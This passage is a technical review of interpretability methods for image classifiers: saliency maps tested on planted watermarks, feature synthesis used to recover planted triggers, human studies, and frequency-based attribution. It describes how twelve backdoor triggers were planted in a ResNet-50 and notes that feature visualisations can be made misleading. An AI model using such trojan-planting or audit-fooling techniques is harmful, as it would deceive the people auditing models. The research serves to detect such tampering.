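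The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on new pictures with the same 80/20 split, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did so 88% to 90% of the time, whichever test set was used.

The team then divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by that of all pixels in the image. This ratio equals the watermark's share of the attribution divided by its share of the area. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark gets no extra importance. Since the watermark covers 12% of the image, a ratio of 2 means that it gets 24% of the attribution.

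They tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, an older technique that supplies one of the rules used in guided backpropagation. The table shows the ratios for test pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. Without the watermark, all ratios for the same pictures were between 1.0 and 1.2.

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
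|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε variant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ variant | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The first column is barely higher than the second, and the third is the highest for every method. If the maps mainly showed what the network had learned to rely on, the first column would be clearly higher than the others. When Clark and colleagues compared only the first two kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative explained 2% to 3%. They conclude that conspicuous image structure drives the maps, largely independently of the model.

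The third column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a watermark can affect the output of a network trained without watermarks. These networks ranked dogs above cats 90% of the time on clean pictures, 87% when half of each class had the watermark and 85% when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark seems to have shifted their output towards "cat", so a map that marks it may be correct.

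The second column is harder to justify. The uninformative watermark hardly affected those networks' performance, yet it received nearly as much importance as the informative one. Some importance would be justified, because the logo is translucent and a network may need its pixels to identify what lies underneath. But the team expected this effect to raise the second column above the third, and the second was lower. The difference between informative and uninformative watermarks was also bound to be modest, because the first kind of network still recognised most animals without any watermark.

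Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which may have hidden part of the difference. An informative watermark should push the score towards "dog" in most pictures, while an uninformative one could push it either way, so averaging signed maps over many pictures might separate the two.

Zhou and colleagues' best result, a share of 69% for a region covering 40% of the image, is a ratio of about 1.7. GradientSHAP gave the same ratio for a watermark that carried no information. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ratio for a region that size can't exceed 2.5, but a ratio of 1.7 doesn't by itself prove that a map has detected reliance.

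### What bright pixels do to the maps

To find out why these methods highlight the watermark, Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel encoding so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks performed just as well. Yet with GradientSHAP and the ε variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on images with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ variant of LRP still assigned the watermark extra importance.

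This follows largely from the formulas. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel value. A light pixel coded as 0.9 becomes 0.1 after the reversal, so a gradient of the same size gives it a ninth of the importance. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the pixel value, so reversing the code would only flip its sign. Clark and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so their result may not apply to these methods.

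Their second experiment is one of the few tests of a feature that covers the whole image, for which the attribution share is useless. They separated each of 30,000 pictures of animals or vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much importance the maps gave to lightness. For one set of networks, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. For a second set, they altered the same number of pictures in each class. They trained a third set only on pictures with normalised lightness.

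The first set of networks relied heavily on lightness. They ranked the classes correctly 97% of the time on similar pictures but only 64% of the time when lightness was no longer linked to the class. For four of the five methods, however, the importance of the lightness channel depended mainly on the brightness of the test picture, with brighter pictures getting more and darker ones less, regardless of training. A dark picture was as strong a clue as a bright one, so importance should have risen for both.

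Deconvolution gave slightly more importance to lightness for both dark and bright pictures, and only in the networks for which lightness was informative, as it should. But it failed to distinguish the informative watermark from the uninformative one, so this success may not carry over to other features. Both experiments used one type of small CNN and default settings for every method.

Clark and colleagues also question the example of the tag that LRP revealed in horse photographs, because a tag that stands out might appear in a map even if the classifier ignored it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures and confirmed that the classifier used the tag. Their maps also highlighted it for only one of the two models they compared. Maps that reflected only the photograph would not differ between models, although the two models also needed different versions of LRP.

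### Planted and natural artefacts

The three studies support using saliency maps to form a suspicion about a visible artefact in one place, but not to confirm it. The maps usually give such an artefact extra importance, often whether or not the network relies on it. For blur, hue and noise, the best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found negative results for all five methods they tried. The blur scores of Adebayo and colleagues suggest the same but are less reliable evidence.

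*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes naturally occurring artefacts of this kind as common across popular datasets and tasks. They differ from planted artefacts in several ways, most of which make them harder to find.

With random labels, the planted artefact is the only useful clue. A natural artefact competes with real features and predicts the label only some of the time, so a correct map should divide importance between the two, in a proportion nobody knows. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner's marks may cover the entire image, whereas most of the planted artefacts had a border. A map can pick up the contrast between a blurred area and a sharp one next to it, but a photograph that is blurred all over has no such contrast.

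Planted artefacts also tend to be conspicuous. Clark and colleagues warn that tests with artificial lesions in medical images may therefore overstate how well the methods work. They call for planted features that blend in, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to make more realistic ones.

Newer audits try to find natural artefacts by combining the maps of many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by their importance across a dataset. It then compares the rankings of the network under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute of the people in the images, which provides the comparison that a single map lacks. But *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that adding up maps across a dataset assumes the artefact contributes in the same place in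 every image. This may be true of a hospital tag, but noise and colour casts have no particular location.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets the maps of a real model. Developers would first train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their method highlights it. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier for tissue slides uses blur could randomise the labels, blur the slides of one class and check whether the maps highlight the blur.

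Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a control network, trained on slides where blur is equally common in both classes. If the two networks' maps look alike, developers can't use the method to determine whether the real classifier relies on blur. A successful dry run is evidence only for the kind of artefact that the developers thought to plant.

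## Can people recognise a style or texture from synthesised images?

A saliency map can show a planted artefact only in an image that contains it. Class-score maximisation doesn't need such an image, so in principle it could reveal even a planted style that covers the whole picture. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting small pictures, styles and natural objects in an image classifier, then asking people to recognise them from synthesised images.

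### Twelve triggers in one network

The team trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 for two more passes over a slightly altered training set. This planted 12 triggers, which are artefacts that make the network output a chosen wrong class. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by only 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the triggers are patches, 64 by 64 pixel pictures that the team pasted into random places in the photographs. They blurred the edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. Another four are styles, which the team applied by using style transfer to make the whole photograph look like a source image. The last four are natural objects, such as forks, that some photographs already contained, so the team only had to change the labels. They altered 1 in 3,000 images for each patch or style and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 for each object.

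Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph, and the other half work on only one class. For example, the jellybean style should make the network label a piggy bank as a ruler, but should not change its label for a dog. To teach the network this distinction, the team paired each relabelled piggy bank with a photograph of something else in the same style, which kept its original label.

The success rate in the table is how often the trigger worked on photographs outside the training set.

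| Trigger | Type | Works on | Planted answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | patch | anything | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | patch | anything | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | style | anything | vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | style | anything | ice cream | 100% |
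| Jellybeans | style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | style | ladles | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | object | anything | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | object | anything | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | object | anything | mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | object | anything | spoonbill | 42.8% |

The network learned the styles about as reliably as the patches and far more reliably than the objects. So if people recognise the objects but not the styles, it can't be because the network learned the styles too weakly.

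### Nine ways to make the pictures

The team made pictures for each trigger with nine methods, only two of which maximise a class score. Both start from scratch and raise the score of the planted answer, so for the jaguar style they maximise "vizsla". One uses the Fourier parametrisation as its image prior, and the other uses a small pattern-generating network (CPPN).

Two more methods use the same priors but maximise units in the layer just before the class scores. To choose the units, the team doubled each unit's response in turn and kept the ten that raised the target score most.

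TABOR, a method for recovering triggers from tampered networks, searches for a pattern that changes the network's classification when added to photographs, and a mask that limits where the pattern goes. It had worked on triggers of a few pixels but performed poorly on larger ones. For the styles, Casper and colleagues used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties so that the pattern could cover the whole image.

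The remaining four methods optimise a patch. The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels directly, with a penalty on total variation. Two "robust feature-level" methods produce the patch with an image generator, one by changing the generator's internal responses and the other by retraining its weights. The fourth, SNAFUE, compares synthetic patches of this kind with real image patches. It picks the real patches that cause the most similar responses in the network, then keeps those that best fool the network.

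| Method | What it makes | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Class score, Fourier prior | whole image | among the worst |
| Class score, pattern-generating network | whole image | among the best |
| Inner units, Fourier prior | whole image | among the worst |
| Inner units, pattern-generating network | whole image | worse than using the class score |
| TABOR | pattern added to photographs | among the worst |
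| Adversarial patch | patch | in between |
| Robust feature-level patch (two versions) | patch | among the best |
| SNAFUE | patch from a real image | among the best |

### What people recognised

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of nine methods and one with pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants saw ten pictures and chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were images for patch and style triggers, and words for object triggers. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning.

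With the best method, people found the right trigger 49% of the time on average. They did slightly better when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the difference was within the margin of error.

No method worked in general on the styles, but this benchmark and a competition the following year together produced several that helped people recognise all the patches and objects.

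Multiple choice can also make a failed method look successful. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that for some styles the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. If 100 people guess at random, the score will rarely exceed 19%. But if they all choose the option with the closest colours, the score could be anything, even if no one recognised a style.

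The two versions of class-score maximisation used the same network and objective, but one was among the best methods and the other among the worst. The choice of image prior can therefore determine whether people recognise a trigger at all. The better prior favours broad shapes, which may help people recognise a smiley or a fork more than wood grain.

### Could these methods have shown a style?

A patch has little room to show a style. The planted patches cover 8% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Each entry of the Gram matrix used in style transfer sums the product of two responses over the whole image. A synthesised patch of the same size has about a twelfth of the positions, so to produce the whole sum by itself, it would need products about twelve times as large and responses about 3.5 times as strong. The rest of the photograph would also still have its own style.

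A patch could still contain jaguar spots, which would be enough for a participant to pick the right option. But the search selects for whatever changes the classifier's answer most within a small area, and a vizsla's face might change it more than spots would.

SNAFUE seems better placed, because its 265,457 candidate images include 57,500 from OpenSurfaces, a catalogue of surface appearance. However, it discards any candidate for which the network ranks the planted answer among its top ten classes. This rule is meant to remove pictures of real vizslas, but it will also remove any close-up of jaguar fur that sets off the trigger, because the network will classify it as a vizsla. The same rule may have hurt SNAFUE's results on patches. When the team added the four patch triggers themselves to the candidates, SNAFUE returned only two of them among its ten best.

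Class-score maximisation can fill the whole image, but it has a different problem with the jellybeans and the wood grain. The network learned to associate jellybean style with "ruler" only on a piggy bank, so jellybeans alone shouldn't raise the score much, and the picture would have to contain both jellybeans and a piggy bank. Methods that work on real photographs of piggy banks avoid this problem, but most of them can only add a patch. Of the nine methods, only TABOR used photographs of the right class and could also change the whole image, and its pictures were noise.

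In the same paper, the team also tested 16 saliency methods, ten of them based on gradients, but only on the four patches. They pasted the patches into 100 photographs and correlated each saliency map with a mask of the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the output, consistently beat a simple edge detector. The plain gradient beat the edge detector by a modest margin on average.

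This test can't be extended to styles because the mask would have the same value at every pixel, and correlation with a constant is undefined. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence on whether synthesis or saliency reveals a style better.

### The 2024 competition

The follow-up competition used the same ResNet-50. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes four new methods, including one that set a new record on the 12 triggers. That method trains a generator to make patches that cause the planted answer. It penalises patches that look like the planted class, because a search for the cause of "bullfrog" can otherwise return an image of a bullfrog.

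Prototype Generation, the entry closest to class-score maximisation, had the same problem. Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed it, optimised the pixels directly, with weak priors and a diversity term to make the pictures differ. They found that maximising the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the class's stronger natural features. An objective based on cosine similarity reduced this but didn't remove it. They think reliable results would require optimising more pictures at once and carefully tuning the diversity term.

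A toy calculation shows why the synthesised image contains the natural features rather than the style. Suppose a vizsla adds 10 to the "vizsla" score and the jaguar style adds 6, but combining them spoils the dog's smooth coat, which lowers the score by 8. Together they score 8, so the highest-scoring image contains only the dog. A photograph of a car has no dog's coat to spoil, so adding the style would raise the score by the full 6, which could still be enough to change the classifier's answer.

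Entrants could also guess four secret triggers by any method. The developers of Prototype Generation used it to identify three (a spoon, a carrot and a chair), but they mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. Two other teams identified all four. The secret triggers were all objects, so this part of the competition provides no evidence about whether people can recognise styles.

The styles among the public triggers remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to interpret styles, or that the styles may be too hard for crowdworkers to recognise.

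People agreed so little about the texture of style-transfer images in the study by Kim and colleagues that they might also fail to match ten real jaguar-styled photographs to the jaguar. If so, even a perfect synthesis method would fail the survey. A control group shown real triggered photographs would test this, but neither report describes one.

The network may also have learned something other than what people see in the source image. To tell the four styles apart, it needed more than a general side effect of style transfer, but the typical colours of each style might have been enough. In that case, a synthesised image could show those colours correctly and people could still be unable to choose between options with similar colours.

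In *Rethinking Interpretation* (2023), Akhtar and Jalwana reported a more encouraging result with another way of visualising a class. They look for a single pattern that pushes many different photographs towards the class when applied to them. At each step, they average the gradient over a batch of 128 photographs, update the pattern and limit its overall size. For three tampered VGG-16 networks, the resulting pictures contained visible traces of the trigger. In one network, a Nike logo caused images to be classified as "castle", and the logo appeared in the picture for that class.

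They judged the pictures by eye and didn't test whether anyone could recognise a trigger without already knowing what it was. They tested no styles, and they say their study doesn't cover triggers people can't see. Still, their pattern covers the whole image and works on real photographs, so the method would be a reasonable candidate for the style test.

### Can people match a texture to a unit?

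A style trigger has to compete with the natural features of its class. Single channels in the early and middle layers are an easier case, because some respond mainly to a texture or colour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw pictures that made one channel of InceptionV1 respond very strongly or very weakly. They then judged which of two photographs would activate the channel more.

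Participants were right 82% of the time with pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised pictures and 73% for photographs when participants saw only one example instead of nine.

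Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers, including the early ones, where the synthesised pictures show stripes, colours and textures. This is the best evidence that people can recognise simple non-semantic features in them. But the test was easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses, and someone could match them by colour without being able to name the texture.

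The photographs may also have had an unfair advantage. If a channel responded to dogs' eyes, for example, its top photographs would show whole dogs, and so would the photograph that participants had to choose. They could answer correctly without knowing that only the eyes mattered. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that synthesis separates what makes a channel respond from features that merely occur alongside it.

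Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. They placed one square where it reduced the channel's response most and the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose which copy activated the channel more. Fifty crowdworkers took part for each kind of example.

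| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesised pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

People got 60% right without any examples, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would matter more. With synthesised images, they got 67% right. Photographs helped about as much, as did a mixture of the two and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important part. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that synthesised images give people a better causal understanding than simpler examples.

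But the test can only measure whether participants know where a feature is. The covered square takes up 16% of the photograph. If a channel responds evenly to a texture that fills the image, its average response falls by about the same amount wherever the square is placed. A participant could know exactly which texture the channel detects and still have to guess between the two copies. The study's negative result is therefore weaker evidence about textures than about eyes and wheels.

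### Does the network process these pictures like photographs?

People may learn something from a picture even if the network processes it very differently from a photograph. If a picture made for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, the layers leading up to the class score should respond to it much as they do to photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used class-score maximisation to make ten pictures for each of ten random classes.

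In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the responses to two images. To make the layers comparable, they put the results on a common scale:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{picture}}$ is the average correlation between synthesised pictures and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean that a picture of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

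The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other sets of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar object still caused more similar responses than a synthesised picture and a photograph of its class did. However, synthesised pictures may differ from the training photographs much more than either of these sets does.

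They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a synthesised image may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they expect similar responses to both in the middle and upper layers, where units respond to parts of objects. For questions about texture and noise, low-level features matter too. If a synthesised image for "leopard" causes unusual responses in the layers that detect textures, the texture it shows may not be the one the network uses to recognise leopards in photographs.

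However, the measure may exaggerate the difference because it compares the responses position by position. In the largest layer, it correlates 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). For example, a channel that responds to spots might give 1, 0, 1, 0 for a photograph and 0, 1, 0, 1 for a synthesised image. Both images would contain the same amount of the same texture, but the correlation would be −1.

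The scale accounts for differences in layout between photographs of one class. But these photographs often have the object near the middle, while a synthesised picture may fill the frame with copies of a small motif. Layout matters less in the last layers because they have few positions, and this could partly explain why the similarity rises. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

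Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass, although it doesn't show that the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They recommend using synthesised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. They also show that someone with access to a network can make the pictures synthesised from it completely misleading while hardly changing its outputs on photographs.

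### What the highest-scoring image can't tell

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better method could guarantee reliable pictures. Their theorem assumes ideal conditions for the viewer. Let $f$ map images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to a unit's output, scaled to the same range. The viewer gets an image with the highest output, an image with the lowest, and both outputs, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They can then use any rule to predict the output for other images.

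Always predicting the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any prediction $D$ that the viewer derives from this information, there is a function $f'$ with the same two images and outputs such that

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

A single-pixel image shows why. Suppose one unit outputs 0 until the pixel's value reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 as the pixel becomes white. Another rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from black to 0.5, then stays at 1. For both units, a black pixel gives the lowest output and a white pixel gives the highest. At 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so any prediction based only on the black and white images is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

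The theorem holds for arbitrary functions and for neural networks, including networks that fit some set of training data as well as possible. It also holds if the viewer knows that the function is piecewise linear or monotonic. Knowing that the function is convex only lowers the guaranteed error to a quarter of the range. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether an image's output is closer to the highest or the lowest value, unless they know a strict enough limit on how fast the function can change.

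The picture was the weight pattern in the linear case of class-score maximisation, but here even a linear function of several pixels fails the test because pixel values are limited. If they must lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are 3, −1, 0 and 2, the highest-scoring image has values of 1, 0, anything and 1, so it doesn't show the difference between the weights 3 and 2. A penalty on contrast keeps the pixels proportional to the weights, and Geirhos and colleagues note that such a penalty could make the prediction reliable for linear functions. Their theorem therefore applies to the plain maximum but not to every method with an image prior.

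The theorem is also a worst-case result: it shows that misleading cases always exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The 82% accuracy in the study by Borowski and colleagues is consistent with the theorem, because the units of a real network may happen to be ones that people interpret correctly. The theorem also applies when the examples are real photographs, since they too show only where the output is highest.

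There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues used data from an earlier human study of 84 units and measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of synthesis. People did better on units where the gradient changed direction less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But another measure of simplicity, based on how far the whole search deviated from a straight line, was unrelated to how well people did (0.02).

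The same limitation applies to texture and shape. Let $s$ and $t$ measure, from 0 to 1, how well an image's shape and texture fit "leopard". One classifier might compute the smaller of the two, another the larger and a third their average. All three would give the highest possible score to a spotted animal with the right outline, so synthesis could produce that picture for any of them. On a piece of leopard-print fabric, where $s$ is 0 and $t$ is 1, their scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. The synthesised picture shows that an image with spots can score highly, but only a test on images like the fabric would show whether the classifier needs the outline too.

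## Which other methods and tests make non-semantic features easier to explain?

Someone has to suspect that a leopard classifier relies on spots before they would think to test it on leopard-print fabric. Pixel maps and synthesised images often give no hint of such a feature when it is a texture, a tint or fine noise. Some newer methods therefore compute the gradient over waves or small patterns instead of single pixels. Others make synthesised images easier to interpret by using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture step by step. With either approach, someone still has to test the suspected feature by changing it and measuring how the class score responds.

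### A gradient over patterns

Any image is a sum of fixed patterns, each with its own strength. In the usual description, each pattern is a single lit pixel. A Fourier transform uses waves that run across the whole image instead. A wavelet transform uses short ripples of several sizes, each confined to one region. If $b_{ki}$ is the value of pattern $k$ at pixel $i$, and $z_k$ is the strength of that pattern, the image is

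$$x_i = \sum_k z_k b_{ki}.$$

Raising $z_k$ a little changes every pixel in proportion to $b_{ki}$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \, b_{ki}.$$

Multiplying the pixel gradient by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products estimates how much the score would change if the image contained slightly more of that pattern.

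The ring of eight pixels that alternate between black and white shows what this achieves. Its texture score $S$, the sum of squared differences between neighbours, was 8, and its pixel map was uniform. In wave coordinates, the ring has only two ingredients, a uniform grey and the alternating pattern. If each pattern has a squared length of 1, both have a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. Let $E_k$ be the total squared strength of the waves with $k$ cycles around the ring. The texture score then becomes

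$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{4} 4 \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{8}\right) E_k.$$

The factors for zero to four cycles are 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 and 4. The grey part contributes nothing, and the alternating part contributes 4 times 2, so Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score of 8 to the highest frequency. Black and mid-grey baselines give the same result here, although their results differed in pixels.

For the brightness score $T$, a black baseline assigns the whole attribution of 8 to the uniform pattern. The same baseline gave $S$ and $T$ identical pixel maps, but the new attributions show which classifier responds to stripes and which to brightness. Keeping the red, green and blue channels separate would similarly help identify a tint, since the uniform pattern in the red channel is an even reddening of the whole picture.

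The new coordinates don't add any gradient information, because one can calculate the pixel gradient from the pattern gradient and vice versa. But they change the result of taking absolute values or adding up a group of entries. For a uniform grey ring, the pixel gradient of $S$ is zero everywhere, so every sum of products is zero too, and the map for "blurred" is still blank.

Sharp outlines contain both broad and fine waves, so importance at high frequencies could come from the edge of a wing as well as from fur or noise. For example, a ring of four black pixels followed by four white ones has two clean edges, no stripes and a texture score of 2. Half of that score comes from waves with one cycle and half from waves with three cycles, which is close to the finest possible.

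### Wavelets on photographs

Fourier waves cover the whole image, so they give little information about where a pattern is. Wavelets have a rough position as well as a scale. Kasmi and colleagues use wavelets in the Wavelet Attribution Method. One version averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and another integrates them from a baseline.

The wavelet coefficients of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were ranked by importance, then added or removed in that order. The middle column of the table gives the faithfulness score that Muzellec and colleagues used for filtered gradients. The last column comes from a different test, which removes random sets of features and checks whether removing sets with more total importance causes larger drops. Both columns show averages over four networks.

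| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Correlation for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Wavelets, averaged | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| Wavelets, integrated | 0.373 | 0.171 |

The large advantage in the middle column disappears in the last one, possibly because the first test compares different kinds of picture. A few coarse wavelet coefficients give a blurred version of the whole animal, while the same number of pixels gives scattered dots. A classifier might recognise the blurred animal more easily even if the ranking were mediocre. Adding wavelet coefficients from coarse to fine, without using the network to rank them, would show how much the ranking contributes.

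The maps locate objects better than Grad-CAM does. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, their brightest point fell on the right object 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 53% for Grad-CAM. This test covers only objects, so it provides little evidence about tints or noise.

Kasmi and colleagues also add up the importance at each scale, which is more relevant to non-semantic features. Over 1,000 photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did, as expected, because adversarial training penalises dependence on faint patterns. But even networks with random weights put more importance on coarse scales, which makes a single network's profile hard to interpret and explains why the integrated maps changed less than the averaged ones in the weight-randomisation test.

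Kasmi and colleagues also searched for the fewest wavelet coefficients that keep a class score high, and could often discard up to 90% of them. As the search became stricter, the background disappeared first, then the colours, and finally the shape of the object. They take the remaining images as evidence of a reliance on texture. The images suggest that texture can be enough for a high score, but a network may also be able to reach a high score without it. They suggest repeating the search on a network trained to prefer shape, which would be a good check on whether the method tends to keep texture regardless of the network.

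Kasmi and colleagues' most interesting case involves solar panels in aerial photographs. A classifier found a panel in one image but missed the same panel in a cleaner image from another source. The pixel maps did little to explain why. In the wavelet map of the first image, some of the importance lay at the finest scale, mostly on background noise that the second image lacked. They suggest that the classifier had been relying on this noise. This explanation is specific, and few people would have thought of it, but it is based on one pair of images, which may differ in other ways.

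Naming the feature is harder than the scale labels suggest. The simplest wavelets, called Haar wavelets, compare pixel 1 with pixel 2, pixel 3 with pixel 4 and so on at the finest scale. At the next scale they compare pixels 1 and 2 with pixels 3 and 4. If a ring reads 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, the pixels in each pair are equal, so its whole texture score of 4 falls on the coarser scale. Rotate the ring by one pixel to get 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the whole score moves to the finest scale. The texture hasn't changed at all. (The strengths of the Fourier waves would stay the same.)

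Kasmi and colleagues say that the choice of wavelet affects how to interpret a map, but not the insertion and deletion scores. For images, three types of wavelet gave scores identical to eight decimal places. Such exact agreement is surprising, because adding coefficients one at a time produces different intermediate pictures for each type.

### Removing frequencies one at a time

In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to work with waves. Removing a pixel means replacing it with some colour, even if that colour is black, but a wave can be removed by setting its strength to zero. They argue that this makes removal tests reliable. It does avoid having to choose a replacement colour, but a photograph without some of its waves may still look unlike anything in the training data, and the network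 may perform badly on it for that reason.

Their method first changes the photograph by a few gradient steps that reduce the network's loss. It then compares the Fourier transforms of the two images. If $|z_k|$ is the strength of wave $k$ in the original, and $\Delta_k$ is how much more of that same wave the altered image contains, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{score}_k = |z_k| + 2\Delta_k.$$

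A strong wave therefore gets a high score even if the gradient steps do not change it. How much this matters depends on the step size, which was large in their experiments.

With this ranking, a vision transformer's prediction stayed the same for 80% of ImageNet photographs when only 4% of the waves remained. For a ResNet-50, the figure was 15% of the waves. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues removed waves from each end of the ranking and measured the area between the two confidence curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. As controls, they also ranked waves by frequency and by energy (their strength in the photograph), neither of which depends on the network.

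| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Energy of the wave | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Frequency of the wave | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Best pixel method | 2.87 | 3.00 |

Both the method and the energy ranking beat the pixel maps by a wide margin. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from using waves instead of pixels, and only a little from using information about the classifier. The wavelet study could have the same problem.

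In one example that does concern colour, a vision transformer labelled a photograph of a kite, the bird of prey, as a bustard. After Liu and colleagues removed the 15 highest-scoring waves, it gave the right answer. The removed waves formed a yellowish background like the one in many bustard photographs, whereas kites usually appear against a blue sky. Liu and colleagues infer that the network had associated the yellow background with bustards. This is plausible, and a pixel map could hardly have shown it, but they chose the example because removing so few waves corrected the label, so it may not be typical.

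Across all the misclassified photographs, removing at most a thousandth of the waves corrected 25% to 28% of the errors. Removing random waves corrected 3%, and removing waves ranked by frequency corrected 20% to 22%. Ranking them by energy worked about as well as the paper's method, with no significant difference. The correction of the kite is therefore weak evidence that the method found the feature that caused the error.

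In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) still produce a pixel map, but they disturb the image's low and high frequencies separately while computing it. The boundary between the two bands is the radius in the spectrum that contains 90% of the photograph's energy. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, from 0 for high frequencies only to 1 for low frequencies only. At each step they average the gradient over 20 disturbed copies, then move the image towards a different classification.

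The tests covered five networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With the best fixed balance for each network, the average insertion score was 0.425, compared with 0.403 for AttEXplore, an earlier method that disturbs all frequencies alike. The largest gain was 15.4%. Without the split between frequency bands, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so the split matters. Localisation improved clearly for one network, but results were mixed for the others.

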